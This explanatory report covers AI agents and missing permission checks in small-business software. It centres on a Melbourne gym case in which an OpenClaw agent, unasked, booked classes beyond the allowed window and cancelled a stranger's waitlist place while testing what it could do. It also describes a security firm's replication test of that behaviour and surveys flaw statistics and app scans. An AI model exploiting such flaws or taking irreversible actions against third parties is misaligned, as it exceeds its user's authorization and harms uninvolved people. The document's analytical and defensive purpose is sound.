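# AI agents and security flaws in small-business software

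## A gym waitlist, an AI agent and a missing permission check

Many small businesses take bookings, orders and memberships through software that another company writes and runs. Customers use it through a website or an app, and it holds records belonging to different people, such as their reservations and places in a queue. The software has to make sure that customers can change only what they are allowed to. Some products don't, and the flaw can go unnoticed for a long time because people who use only the normal buttons and menus seldom run into it.

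An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) with tools that let it carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as browsing, booking or buying. Agents do not always stick to a program's buttons and menus, and may use a flaw they come across in a business's software to get the task done. *Incidental exploitation* means that an agent uses a flaw in someone else's system during a task that its user did not intend as an attack. In August 2026, Australian journalists reported a case at a gym in Melbourne.

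### The errand

The user was Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda, according to Men's Fitness. Bird had been experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's accounts. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so Bird ran it on Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, and gave it instructions over WhatsApp. He had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of the BBC's report.

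Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported Bird's story on 10 August. The most detailed retelling is The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Bird kept ending up on the waitlist for a popular morning class at his gym, so he had the agent handle the booking. The agent first found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and it reserved some for him.

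Bird then asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the waitlist for a class, where he was fourth. The agent answered that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations" and that it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the first person on the waitlist. Bird had moved up to third.

He told the agent to reverse the change. At 8.48 that evening it replied that it could not, because the software did not let one member book or queue for another. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the waitlist.

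Bird then had the agent draft an email to the software company about the flaw, read the draft on WhatsApp and told the agent to send it. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post on Affinda's website, Bird wrote that the email explained the problem, suggested fixes and compared the faulty operations with ones that worked properly. He added that the agent wrote it only because he told it to. Security researchers call this kind of private warning responsible disclosure. Reed (2026) noted in *Andrew Bird's OpenClaw Booking Hack Reached No. 1 Waitlist Spot* that it was still unclear in August whether the company had repaired the flaw. The company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place.

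### Why the software refused a booking but allowed a cancellation

When a gym member taps "cancel" in an app, the app sends a request to a server, the computer that holds the bookings. The app sends it through an API (application programming interface), which websites and AI agents can also use without going through the app's screens.

Software should make two checks before granting a request for access to records. Authentication checks who is making the request, usually with a login. Authorization checks whether that person is allowed to do what they're requesting. A hotel that checks every guest's passport and then hands out keys that open every room has authentication without authorization.

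The gym's software had a flaw in authorization that affected only some actions. By the agent's account, the server rejected attempts to make a reservation for someone else or put someone else on a waitlist, but it did not check that a cancellation request came from the member who held the booking. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that authentication failed, since Bird was a genuine member and the agent acted with his permission.

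Developers can easily make this mistake. Booking, queuing and cancelling are separate operations on the server, and unless they all go through one common permission check, each needs its own. If developers forget one check, the others still work. Ordinary use won't reveal the gap, since an app normally shows members a cancel button only next to their own bookings. The Next Web blames developers who think about which users may claim a place but forget to consider which users may take one away. That is a reasonable guess, but the company has not explained the cause.

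The agent could not repair the damage because of the checks that did work. To restore the stranger, it would have had to join the waitlist in the stranger's name, which the server correctly blocked. Staff at the gym or the software company could presumably have put the stranger back by hand.

An *authorization flaw* is a missing or faulty permission check on the server. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software weaknesses, calls the wider class "broken access control". The cancellation fault is a narrower type, an *object-level flaw*, which lets one user read or change a record belonging to another. It is also called broken object level authorization (BOLA) or insecure direct object reference (IDOR). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) notes that this type ranked first in OWASP's 2023 list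 of API risks. OWASP recommends checking permission at every point where the server acts on a record that the request identifies.

The early bookings also exposed an authorization flaw, because the gym's rules did not yet entitle Bird to those reservations. It was not an object-level flaw, since the reservations were his own. The website probably enforced the booking window while the server did not. The security firm Aikido assumed this when it later built an imitation of the gym's system, but the real design is not public. Booking early denies other members a fair chance at a place, while cancelling another member's reservation takes a place from someone who already has it.

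### The gym, its suppliers and the long tail

The gym rented its booking system, so it could not fix the code itself. The *vendor*, the company that writes and runs the software a small business rents, was responsible for that. There is often also a *platform*, a hosting service, site builder, plugin store or app generator that many small sites depend on. The press accounts of the gym case mention no platform. The customers chose a gym and got its software along with it. The agent's suppliers were the makers of OpenClaw and the *model developer*, Anthropic, which trained the AI model the agent used.

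With so many parties involved, a decision can easily harm someone who had no part in it. The vendor decided what its server would check, and Bird decided to give an errand to an agent, but the person harmed was a gym-goer who had no say in either decision. Economists call harm to someone other than the decision-maker an *externality*. The email to the vendor may have led to *remediation*, meaning that somebody found and repaired the flaw, but it did nothing to compensate the gym-goer.

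A neighbourhood gym is part of the *long tail*, the many small organizations and software products that each have few users and little or no security staff. On a chart that ranks organizations by size, a few giants form the tall end and the rest form a long, low tail.

The gym's vendor may not belong in the tail, since Bird described it, without naming it, as "a major software provider". If he was right, one repair would protect the members of every gym that rents the same product. For much of the tail, no single repair would protect so many people. When Schneier (2026) wrote about the case in *AI Genie in the Wild*, on his security blog, one reader replied about a family friend with no software background who is building his own website to rent out a holiday home. A disclosure email about a flaw in that site would go to the friend, who might not understand it. *Melbourne gym hack shows what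 happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) describes the gym's weakness as one that many small businesses share, which may well be true, but one case is not enough to tell how many.

### How reliable the account is

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Bird and the messages his agent sent him. The ABC quoted those messages at some length, which gives the account some support, but they are weaker evidence than a server log because language models sometimes report work they have not done. The vendor, whose records could settle the matter, will not discuss it.

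Bird's post also gives less detail than the ABC's story. He wrote in April that the agent "could cancel" other members' reservations, but not that it had done so, and he did not mention the stranger or the failed attempt to put things right. He may have left out the harm to someone else because he was writing on his employer's website, or the story may have become exaggerated in the four months before the ABC published it. Bird has since deleted the post without saying why, and he declined a BBC interview.

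Some readers don't believe Bird because he works for Affinda, which sells AI products to other businesses, and he used the post to argue that agents are worth the risk. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found that the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion of the case dismissed it for this reason. Commenters on Schneier's blog said much the same, and one noticed that the ABC's story describes the agent as booking "months" ahead in one passage and "several weeks" ahead in another. Schneier took the story as real. He had been using this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks.

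The dates don't fully agree either. SigmaLive puts the events in April, and Reed dates Bird's post to 10 April. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* page, part of a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives 30 April, which is too late if Reed is right. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* puts the errand in August, which is apparently the date of the news rather than of the event. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the errand most likely took place between then and the second week of April. Such errors are common in fast reporting and are no great reason for suspicion.

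Dozens of outlets ran the story within a day, but they were retelling the ABC's report, so the number of reports should not reassure anyone. The AI Incident Database's entry rests on two reports. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

Aikido built an imitation of the gym's booking system with the two flaws that the press had described, connected an April build of OpenClaw running Opus 4.6, and held ten conversations with it. TechRepublic reports that the agent got past the booking limit in nine of them and cancelled another (invented) member's reservation in two, although the researchers never told it to exploit anything. Aikido ran the model without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before acting, and said that more reasoning would probably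 have produced more refusals. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour", which is consistent with two cancellations in ten conversations. The test shows that the model could do what Bird says it did if the software had these flaws, but it cannot establish that the real gym's software had them.

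The flaws are the most believable part of the story, because they are ordinary and Bird described them in April, months before the ABC's report. The stranger was probably removed, but that claim relies on the agent's messages. The exact order of events that evening is the least certain part, and the argument about Bird's own role depends on it.

### Whether the user invited it

Florian Roth, a security researcher, objected on X to the portrayal of the agent as out of control. According to The Next Web's summary, he argued that Bird had explicitly asked whether the agent could put him first on the waitlist, when the gym had no legitimate feature for doing that. Someone who asks for a result that can't be reached by permitted means should hardly be surprised when the agent breaks the rules to get it.

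The Next Web counters Roth's argument by citing the ABC's detail that the first cancellation happened before Bird asked for anything. If so, the argument is much weaker, because the agent removed the stranger while testing what it could do, and Bird's question only revealed it. But Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and SigmaLive both put the cancellation after the question. The passage of the ABC's story that Schneier quotes fits either version. In it, Bird asks, and the agent replies that it has removed someone from the list "as part of the testing of its capabilities".

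Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, took Bird's side. In The Next Web's paraphrase, he argued that AI companies sell agents by showing them book things, so Bird should not have had to specify that his agent book a gym class without hacking. This is a good defence of the original request, but a weaker one for the waitlist, where Bird wanted to get ahead of three people who had queued before him. Still, Bird asked whether this was possible and did not tell the agent to do it. A human assistant would most likely have phoned the gym or said no. Bird says he never meant for anyone to lose a place.

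Roth's objection also does not apply to the early bookings. The agent had already bypassed the booking window before the waitlist came up, when Bird had asked only for a class. Under either account of the evening, the case counts as incidental exploitation, because the term depends on the user's intent and a pushy question about a waitlist does not amount to planning an attack. Legal responsibility is a separate question, which an Australian technology lawyer described to the ABC as unsettled.

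### The government's notice

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice about the case on 11 August, one day after the ABC's story. The notice relied on that story and reported no investigation of its own. ASD (2026) gave the case as an example of the risk of *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

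ASD advised individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person review and approve their actions, particularly where other people or their services are involved. Booking a gym class is a low-risk task, so the advice on choosing tasks would not have stopped Bird. A requirement to approve each action might have, if the agent had asked before running its test. The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow of TechRadar now ends every prompt with an instruction to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. This is easier than approving each action, but it works only if the agent follows the instruction.

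ASD recommended that organizations developing software run security and quality checks suited to their size and risk, scan for vulnerabilities (using AI among other means), and have "appropriate authentication processes". Better authentication would not have saved the stranger's place, because Bird's login was genuine and the software lacked the permission check that should follow it. Scanning is more promising, although a scanner can recognise a wrongful cancellation only if it can identify who owns each booking.

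ASD addressed the notice to small and medium businesses, among others, and urged organizations that provide online services to consider that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". A gym that rents its booking system cannot change the code. It can only ask its vendor whether the server checks who owns a booking before cancelling it, a step ASD did not suggest in the notice.

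## How often security tests and bug reports find authorization flaws

Published figures on how often authorization flaws occur range from under 4% to 100%, mostly because they are percentages of different totals. Some sources give the share of tested applications that have an authorization flaw, while others give the share of reported flaws or attempted attacks that involve one. A gym can't tell from these figures how likely its own booking software is to have such a flaw.

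### OWASP's 3.73% and 100%

The OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications, draws on the largest collection of test results. Security companies and other contributors supplied results for more than 2.8 million applications for OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). Broken access control ranked first, as it had in 2021. OWASP wrote that, on average, 3.73% of the applications had one or more of the 40 weakness types in this category.

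OWASP gives a very different figure on its separate page about broken access control. The page's opening sentence, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *#1 category on the OWASP Top 10*, says that 100% of the applications were "found to have some form of broken access control". The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quoted both figures and called the 100% figure "wilder", but did not try to reconcile them.

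The 100% is probably a wording error. OWASP's *Top 10 Web Application Security Risks* (2024), which still carried the text of the 2021 edition, said that 94% of applications were "tested for some form of broken access control". That matches the "maximum coverage" of 94.55% in the 2021 data table, which survives in *A01:2021*, a copy of OWASP's page. Coverage is the share of applications that testers checked for a given weakness type, whether or not they found it. The maximum coverage in the 2025 table is 100%, so OWASP apparently took its number from the same column as before but changed "tested for" to "found to have".

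They seem to have done the same with security misconfiguration, second on the list. In 2021, testers had checked 90% of applications for it. According to the 2025 text, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP Top 10*, 100% had it. Synopsys' *OWASP Top 10* (2023) had already misreported the 94% as the share of applications with flaws.

OWASP's own data rule out a literal 100%. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, repeats OWASP's 2025 table, which lists 1,839,701 "total occurrences" of broken access control. OWASP counts an application once for each weakness type that testers find in it, however often that weakness appears there. If each affected application had only one type, 1.84 million of the 2.8 million applications, or 66%, would be affected. Some surely had several types, so the actual share must be lower.

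The 3.73% appears to be an average over the category's 40 weakness types. *The OWASP Top 10* (2022), a briefing by the US Department of Health and Human Services, defines the incidence rate as the percentage of applications with one particular weakness type, among those an organization tested in a given year. This definition makes more sense than reading 3.73% as the share of applications with any weakness in the category. Under that reading, about 104,000 applications would account for all 1.84 million occurrences, or nearly 18 weakness types each.

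A rough calculation supports this reading. According to the 2025 table, testers looked for the average weakness type in 42.93% of the applications. If they found it in 3.73% of those, 40 types would produce about 1.79 million occurrences in 2.8 million applications, close to the published total.

Both figures can be correct once the wording is fixed. Testers checked every application for at least one weakness in the category, and they found each weakness in an average of 3.73% of the applications they checked for it.

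### From an average to a share of applications

Neither figure gives the share of applications with at least one access-control weakness, but the average allows an illustration. Suppose that each of the 40 types had a 3.73% chance of appearing in an application, and that the types were independent, so that having one made another no more or less likely. An application would then avoid any single type with probability 0.9627, and the chance of having at least one would be:

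1 − 0.9627⁴⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.22 = 0.78

On these assumptions, about 78% of applications would have some form of broken access control.

The weakest assumption is that the weakness types occur independently. A developer who forgets one permission check is more likely to forget another. The types also overlap (the 40 include both "improper access control" and "missing authorization"), so different testers may file the same mistake under different names. Both effects concentrate the occurrences in fewer applications. In the extreme case, if all 40 types always occurred together, the share would drop back to 3.73%. The types also differ in how common they are, with a maximum rate of 20.15%. This raises the result a little, because uneven rates give a higher chance of at least one weakness than equal rates with the same average.

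The 78% estimate also assumes that the rates testers found would hold in the applications they did not check, but they may have looked for a weakness mainly where they expected it. Counting only what testers would have found at the average coverage lowers the estimate to about 48%. This is below the 66% ceiling, but it still assumes independence.

The broken access control category is also much broader than the gym's missing check. It covers several ways of leaking information, and since 2025 it has included server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Even an exact figure for the category would therefore not give the share of applications that let one customer alter another's records.

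The average was 3.81% in 2021, so it has barely changed. This is weak evidence about whether developers have improved, because OWASP used 34 weakness types and far fewer test results that year.

### Shares of flaws and attacks

42Crunch (2026), a company that sells API security tools, reviewed just over 200 API vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 that it had collected for its newsletter. According to daily.dev's *The 5 Most Common API Vulnerabilities in 2026* (2026), 12.5% of these were object-level flaws. Another 12.5% were property-level flaws, where users may open a record but can also see or change parts of it that should be off limits. Function-level flaws, where an ordinary user can carry out an operation meant for staff, made up 10.5%. These three types of authorization flaw together made up 35.5%, compared with 23.5% for broken authentication.

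One in eight of the published flaws was object-level, but we can't infer from that what share of applications had such a flaw. The shares also depend on which flaws people made public and which of those 42Crunch picked for its newsletter.

These figures also depend on how the flaws are sorted. TechTarget's *State of API Security 2026* (2026), a summary of the same 42Crunch report, puts authorization failures at 24.5% instead of 35.5%. Property-level flaws almost certainly account for the difference, because in 42Crunch's *The State of API Security in 2026* (2026), object-level flaws make up nearly half of the authorization findings and function-level flaws just over 40%, which leaves no room for a third large group. The report lists object-level flaws as the largest single category, but the company's press release lists poor input checking, at 28%. A claim that one type of flaw is the most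 common should carry little weight if it depends on how the analyst groups the others.

In nearly 20% of the cases, the API relied on the app or website to enforce the rules. The gym's limit on early bookings probably failed this way.

Other security firms base their figures on different kinds of data. KushoAI's *State of API Security 2026* (2026) draws on the company's own test data, and Salt Labs' *State of API Security 2H 2025* (2025) counts attempted attacks. Wallarm counts API breaches, according to AppSec Santa's *API Security Statistics*.

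| Source | What it counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | The average access-control weakness | 3.73% | Applications checked for that weakness |
| daily.dev, on 42Crunch's data | Object-level flaws | 12.5% | Published API vulnerabilities |
| KushoAI | Object-level flaws | 22% | Security failures in tests |
| Salt Labs | Attacks on object-level flaws | 10% | Attempted attacks |
| AppSec Santa, on Wallarm's data | Object-level and function-level flaws | 15% | API breaches |

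Only the first row concerns applications. Salt Labs' figure reflects what attackers try, which may depend more on their habits than on how many flaws exist. In its data, 96% of the attempts came from authenticated users, a group that includes compromised accounts, insiders and rogue agents, so a login does little to protect against this kind of misuse.

Missing authorization is the third most cited weakness type in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, with 6,798 entries. The top two are long-established ways of injecting hostile code or commands into a website. But public vulnerability databases mainly cover software that customers install themselves. If a vendor quietly fixes a flaw in a booking system it hosts, the flaw may never be listed.

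### What researchers report to HackerOne

*Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) is the best recent source for details of the flaws. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, studied the 200 most upvoted public reports on HackerOne from January 2021 to January 2026 that were tagged as access-control or object-reference flaws. HackerOne runs bug bounty programs, in which organizations invite outside researchers to report flaws, often for a reward.

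Kaur first removed reports that did not concern a specific record, that gave no sign a user had accessed someone else's data, or that lacked technical detail. Of the 122 that remained, 107 went through full classification, in which a language model sorted them by fixed criteria and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Kaur confirmed 84 as object-level flaws.

Fewer than half of the tagged reports therefore described the flaw in question, so simply counting HackerOne's tags would give far too high a number. About ten of the rejected reports were still relevant to agents because they concerned users who broke a business rule with their own records, much as Bird's agent did when it booked classes too early.

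In 35 of the 84 confirmed cases (41.7%), the main fault let a user change or delete something that belonged to another person, or set off some process involving it. The gym's cancellation flaw is of this kind. The proportion was higher in reports from online shops and marketplaces, at 8 of 13. Those cases included ride-hailing services where one user could force a driver to accept a trip. Kaur also counted the cases by what the user could do, whatever the underlying fault, and 39 of the 84 involved some sort of change. Thirteen were deletions, which are often irreversible and which a company is unlikely to notice if it watches only for stolen data.

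Kaur argues that OWASP's guidance concentrates on users who read other people's records, and that testers who follow it will miss many of the cases where users can change those records. The evidence is good enough to support this, because even the study's lowest estimate leaves many such cases. The exact figure of 41.7% is much less certain.

The most upvoted reports are those that other researchers found interesting, and a deleted account probably attracts more votes than a leaked phone number. The 84 cases also come from only 29 programs, and HackerOne's own program (13 cases) and the US Department of Defense (nine) supplied more than a quarter of them. When Kaur gave every program equal weight, the 41.7% fell to 32.4%, slightly below the share for flaws that only let users look up someone else's record. Sampling error alone gives the 41.7% figure a range of roughly 32% to 52%.

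Kaur had low confidence in a quarter of the 84 classifications because those reports implied access to another user's records without demonstrating it. As a check, Kaur classified 20 reports without looking at the model's answers and agreed with the model on 17. They disagreed mostly about whether a case counted as reading or changing records, the distinction on which the 41.7% figure depends.

Bug bounty reports cannot show how common authorization flaws are, because HackerOne does not publish the searches that found nothing. Kaur saw no clear decline between 2023 and 2026, but 36 of the 84 reports had no usable date, so the study provides little evidence about trends.

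### Why automated scanners miss these flaws

A security scanner sends a website many requests and looks for signs of trouble in the replies. This works well when a weakness has a recognisable sign, such as an outdated program or an error message. A missing permission check usually has no such sign. For example, if a server wrongly lets one member cancel another's booking, it sends the same confirmation as for a proper cancellation.

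A scanner that could identify whose booking it was would still need the gym's rules on who else may cancel it. A receptionist may cancel anyone's class, and a parent might be allowed to cancel a child's, but an ordinary member should be able to cancel only their own. These rules differ between businesses, and the scanner can't look them up.

Developers' own tests often have the same gap, because they check that customers can do what they are supposed to do. KushoAI notes that such a flaw passes all of these tests and shows up only when a test deliberately goes beyond the user's permissions. Qualys' *Is Your AppSec Program Built to Close the OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) similarly says that corporate security teams rarely test the APIs behind web forms beyond their documented use. The point is hard to dispute, although both companies sell testing products and have an interest in finding gaps.

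Authentication is easier to standardise than access control. OWASP thinks that ready-made login frameworks have helped reduce authentication failures. A vendor can buy a login system, but its supplier won't know which users should be allowed to cancel a Pilates class. Jeff Williams, who created the OWASP list, says in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* that standard mechanisms for access control exist, but that most applications have specialised needs and developers tend to build their own. These custom systems can each have different flaws.

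Kaur estimates that a simple automated test would catch roughly a fifth to a quarter of the flaws in the HackerOne sample. Finding the others takes a tool or a person that tracks different users and what each of them owns. Flaws that let users change records are also awkward to test for, because a scanner that tries cancellations on a live booking system may cancel a real person's class. Bird's agent removed a stranger from the waitlist this way.

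OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly cover weaknesses that automated tools can find, so it fills two of the ten places on its list from a survey of practitioners. The 3.73% figure therefore probably understates how often developers leave out a permission check.

Unlike a scanner, an AI agent can work out from ordinary language that a reservation belongs to somebody, and it can change its approach after each reply. For this reason, 42Crunch expects agents to uncover flaws that have gone unnoticed for months or years. The company sells products meant to address that danger, but the gym case fits its prediction.

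### Where small firms are missing

Nearly all of this evidence comes from organizations that pay attention to security. The contributors to OWASP's data include Veracode, Bugcrowd and Accenture's Prague office, which sell security testing, so many of the 2.8 million applications presumably belong to their clients. Some small firms are bound to be among them, but nobody can identify them because OWASP asked contributors for each application's industry, region and main programming language, but not the size of the organization that owned it.

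HackerOne's reports are skewed further towards large organizations. To appear in Kaur's sample, an organization had to invite researchers to look for flaws, have staff who could confirm and fix them, and agree to publish the report. GitHub, Mozilla and the Department of Defense can do all of this, but a two-person company that writes software for dance studios probably can't.

Industry surveys are also a poor guide to small businesses. In Akamai's *API Security Impact Study* (2026), the median enterprise had more than 5,900 APIs. Akamai's *API Security Risks in Commerce* (2026) reports that 85% of the commerce organizations surveyed had at least one API security incident in the previous year, most often through missing or weak access controls. Organizations can only report incidents they notice, and many small businesses have no way of noticing them.

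Small firms' software may be worse than these sources suggest, because small developers do less testing and nobody may ever have reviewed their permission checks. But a small program also performs fewer operations, so it has fewer places where a check can be missing. Scans of plugins and AI-built apps give more direct evidence on this than these sources do.

Many small businesses also rent their software from large vendors, and Kaur's sample includes some of these, such as Shopify, which runs online stores for many small merchants. When a researcher reports a flaw and Shopify fixes it, its merchants benefit even if they have no security staff. A gym whose vendor has no program for such reports has to rely on the vendor's own tests.

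## Scans of the software small businesses use

Security researchers have scanned many small websites, plugins and AI-built apps for access flaws, and have found thousands of sites that let strangers see private records. The scans cover more products with few users than OWASP's test results or bug bounty reports do, because owners don't have to take part. They don't show that small products are less secure than the average application, since none tested large firms' software the same way.

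### WordPress plugins

WordPress is free software for building websites. Owners install plugins from many developers to add a shop, a booking form or a payment button. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counted 11,334 new flaws in WordPress software in 2025, 42% more than the year before. Of these, 91% were in plugins and nearly all the rest were in themes, which control a site's appearance. WordPress itself had six, all minor.

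In 46% of cases the developer had not released a fix by the time the flaw became public. Wordfence (2026), another WordPress security company, counted 598 flaws in the three weeks to 4 January, of which 270 (45%) had no patch. The two companies probably list many of the same flaws, so the second figure adds little independent support. The usual advice to keep plugins updated doesn't protect owners against flaws that have no patch.

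The share due to broken access control is less certain. Patchstack says attackers exploited this type most in 2025 but doesn't give its share of new flaws. For 2024, the web design site Colorlib quotes a Patchstack figure of 14.5%. In Wordfence's three weeks of data, missing authorization was the largest type, with 190 of the 598 flaws, or 32%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the companies sort flaws differently and three weeks over the holidays may not be typical.

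None of these figures gives the share of websites at risk, because a flaw in a plugin with a thousand users counts the same as one in a plugin with a million. A weekly list from the plugin company SolidWP includes several small plugins that handle orders or card payments for online shops. Each has more than 1,000 installations and a broken access control flaw with no fix.

A business can't rely on its web host to block attacks that exploit such flaws. In two tests by Patchstack, hosting companies' defences stopped 12% and 26% of attacks. Patchstack sells a competing product, but its explanation that misuse of an access flaw looks like normal traffic from a logged-in user is plausible.

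### Databases without working access rules

On a traditional website, visitors reach the database only through a server, which controls which records they receive. Many newer sites let the visitor's browser query the database directly. Access rules inside the database, often called row-level security, then control which records each person may read or change. This saves the developer a lot of work, but if the rules are missing or wrong, anyone may be able to read every customer's details.

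Developers were making this mistake before AI tools became popular. Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote on his blog about a scan of apps built on Firebase, Google's development platform. The researchers found about 125 million unprotected records across 900 sites, including 106 million email addresses and 20 million passwords.

In September 2026 the security company UpGuard published a scan of about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, a hosted database service. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells such checks, reports that UpGuard found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, equal to about 5% of the sites. Of these databases, 9,104 contained personal data, equal to about 3% of the sites. *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that the affected services also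 held private messages and payment information. The real rate is probably higher, because UpGuard ran only one narrow check on each site.

### Apps built with AI tools

In *vibe coding*, a person describes an app in ordinary language and an AI tool writes it. The Swedish company Lovable runs one of the most popular such tools. Supabase, which has supplied the databases for Lovable's apps since January 2025, says that Lovable's users never ask for a database, because Lovable creates one automatically when an app needs it. An app's owner may therefore not know that there are access rules to check.

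*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes the first large scan of these apps. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, and a colleague checked 1,645 apps that Lovable had featured publicly and found faulty access rules in 170 (10.3%). According to Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*, the exposed data included names, financial information and secret keys for paid AI services, which a stranger could have used to run up charges. The scan covered only home pages and did not log in anywhere, so it probably missed many flaws.

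Two months later Palmer returned to one of the sites, which a Lovable employee maintained, and, without paying, added a record marked as paid. The faulty rules therefore let outsiders change data as well as read it.

Later in 2025, the security company Escape scanned 5,600 apps, most of them made with Lovable. Escape's *Methodology* reports more than 2,000 flaws, over 400 exposed keys and other secrets, and 175 instances of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. It doesn't give the number of affected apps, but if each of the 175 instances came from a different app, about 3% of the apps would have exposed personal data. Escape calls its results a lower bound because it avoided any test that might disrupt a live site.

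In a larger follow-up that appeared in November 2026, the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field, working with the newspaper Handelsblatt, examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), 24,664 of them (71%) sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Many of those records may be harmless, such as a gym's class timetable. In 7,403 projects (21%), the records contained email addresses. Some of these could be public contact addresses, but the examples also include more than 80,000 profiles from a forum and over 200,000 chat messages.

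More than half of the findings in Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws* (2026) were of low severity or purely informational, and 16% of the apps had a critical flaw. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Red Access found about 5,000 items with sensitive corporate data among 380,000 that anyone could open. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), which follows WIRED's report, describes more than 5,000 apps with essentially no security controls. These are different claims, since an app without a login may contain nothing private.

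The most thorough study is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). The researchers collected 9,041 applications with public source code written almost entirely by AI, and picked 200 at random from the 984 that were live web apps. AI tools audited each app's code four times. Two of the researchers then reviewed the surviving findings and kept a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. They found at least one flaw in 91% of the 200 apps and broken access control in 64%.

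| Source | What it checked | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbi Labs, on UpGuard's data | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | Databases with tables anyone could read | 5% |
| Palmer | 1,645 featured Lovable apps | Faulty access rules | 10% |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 AI-built apps using Supabase | Critical flaws of any kind | 16% |
| KIberblick, on Crissy Field's data | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Records with email addresses, sent without a login | 21% |
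| Deng and colleagues | 200 live AI-built apps with public code | Broken access control of any kind | 64% |

The last figure is much higher than the others mainly because the auditors could read the code. This let them find missing checks that matter only after a user logs in, which an outside scan would usually miss. Their sample is limited because businesses that publish their app's source code are unusual.

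### Whether small apps are worse than average

Deng and colleagues report OWASP's figure for broken access control, which is under 4%, alongside their own 64%, and warn readers not to compare the two directly. The warning is right, partly because OWASP's figure is probably the rate for an average weakness type, while 64% is the share of apps with any weakness in the category. The rough estimates of a comparable OWASP share are 48% and 78%, on either side of 64%. These estimates are too crude to show that AI-built apps are as safe as the applications professional testers see, but the apparent seventeenfold gap isn't evidence that AI-built apps are less safe.

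The two big Supabase scans seem to suggest the opposite. They found personal data exposed on 3% of sites in general and email addresses exposed on 21% of Lovable projects. UpGuard's check was much narrower, though, which may explain much of the difference.

In the study by Deng and colleagues, apps of up to 5,000 lines of code had an average of 2.1 flaws, while those of more than 20,000 lines had 12.4. The small apps had more flaws for their length, with 0.85 per thousand lines compared with 0.22. The smallest group had only 15 apps, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Customers have more reason to care about the total than the density, because one flaw is enough to expose a record.

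The security company Xint found that permission checks for individual records work in small apps but become less reliable as an app grows. SecurityWeek reports that flaws in these checks, called object-level flaws, made up 11% of the flaws in Xint's small, newly written apps and 28% in a larger existing one. One large app is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because a larger app has more operations that need a check.

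### What happens when platforms change their defaults

Owners who don't know about access rules won't ask for them, so the security of their apps depends heavily on what the AI tool does without being asked. In more than half of the 1,186 flaws that Deng and colleagues confirmed, the tool had broken a security requirement that nobody had stated. In another 9%, it had protected one part of the app but had not extended that protection to others, which resembles the gym's mistake. In 8%, it had weakened a security check to remove an error or make a feature work.

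Lovable added a security scan in April 2025, a month after Palmer first wrote to the company. Palmer complained that it checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether the rule was correct. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records Lovable's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* says that Lovable and other app builders have since improved their defaults, but faulty access rules are still the most common flaw in its scans of AI-built projects, partly because developers override the defaults.

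The published scans aren't enough to tell whether Lovable's changes worked. Palmer's 10.3% is a share of all the apps in the 2025 scan, while Crissy Field's 21% is a share of only the Lovable projects that use Supabase. The 7,403 projects with exposed email addresses are 4.7% of all 159,041 Lovable projects in Crissy Field's data. The rate therefore either roughly doubled or roughly halved, depending on which total is used. Palmer's sample also came from apps that Lovable had chosen to feature, which were probably more finished than most and had more users' data to expose.

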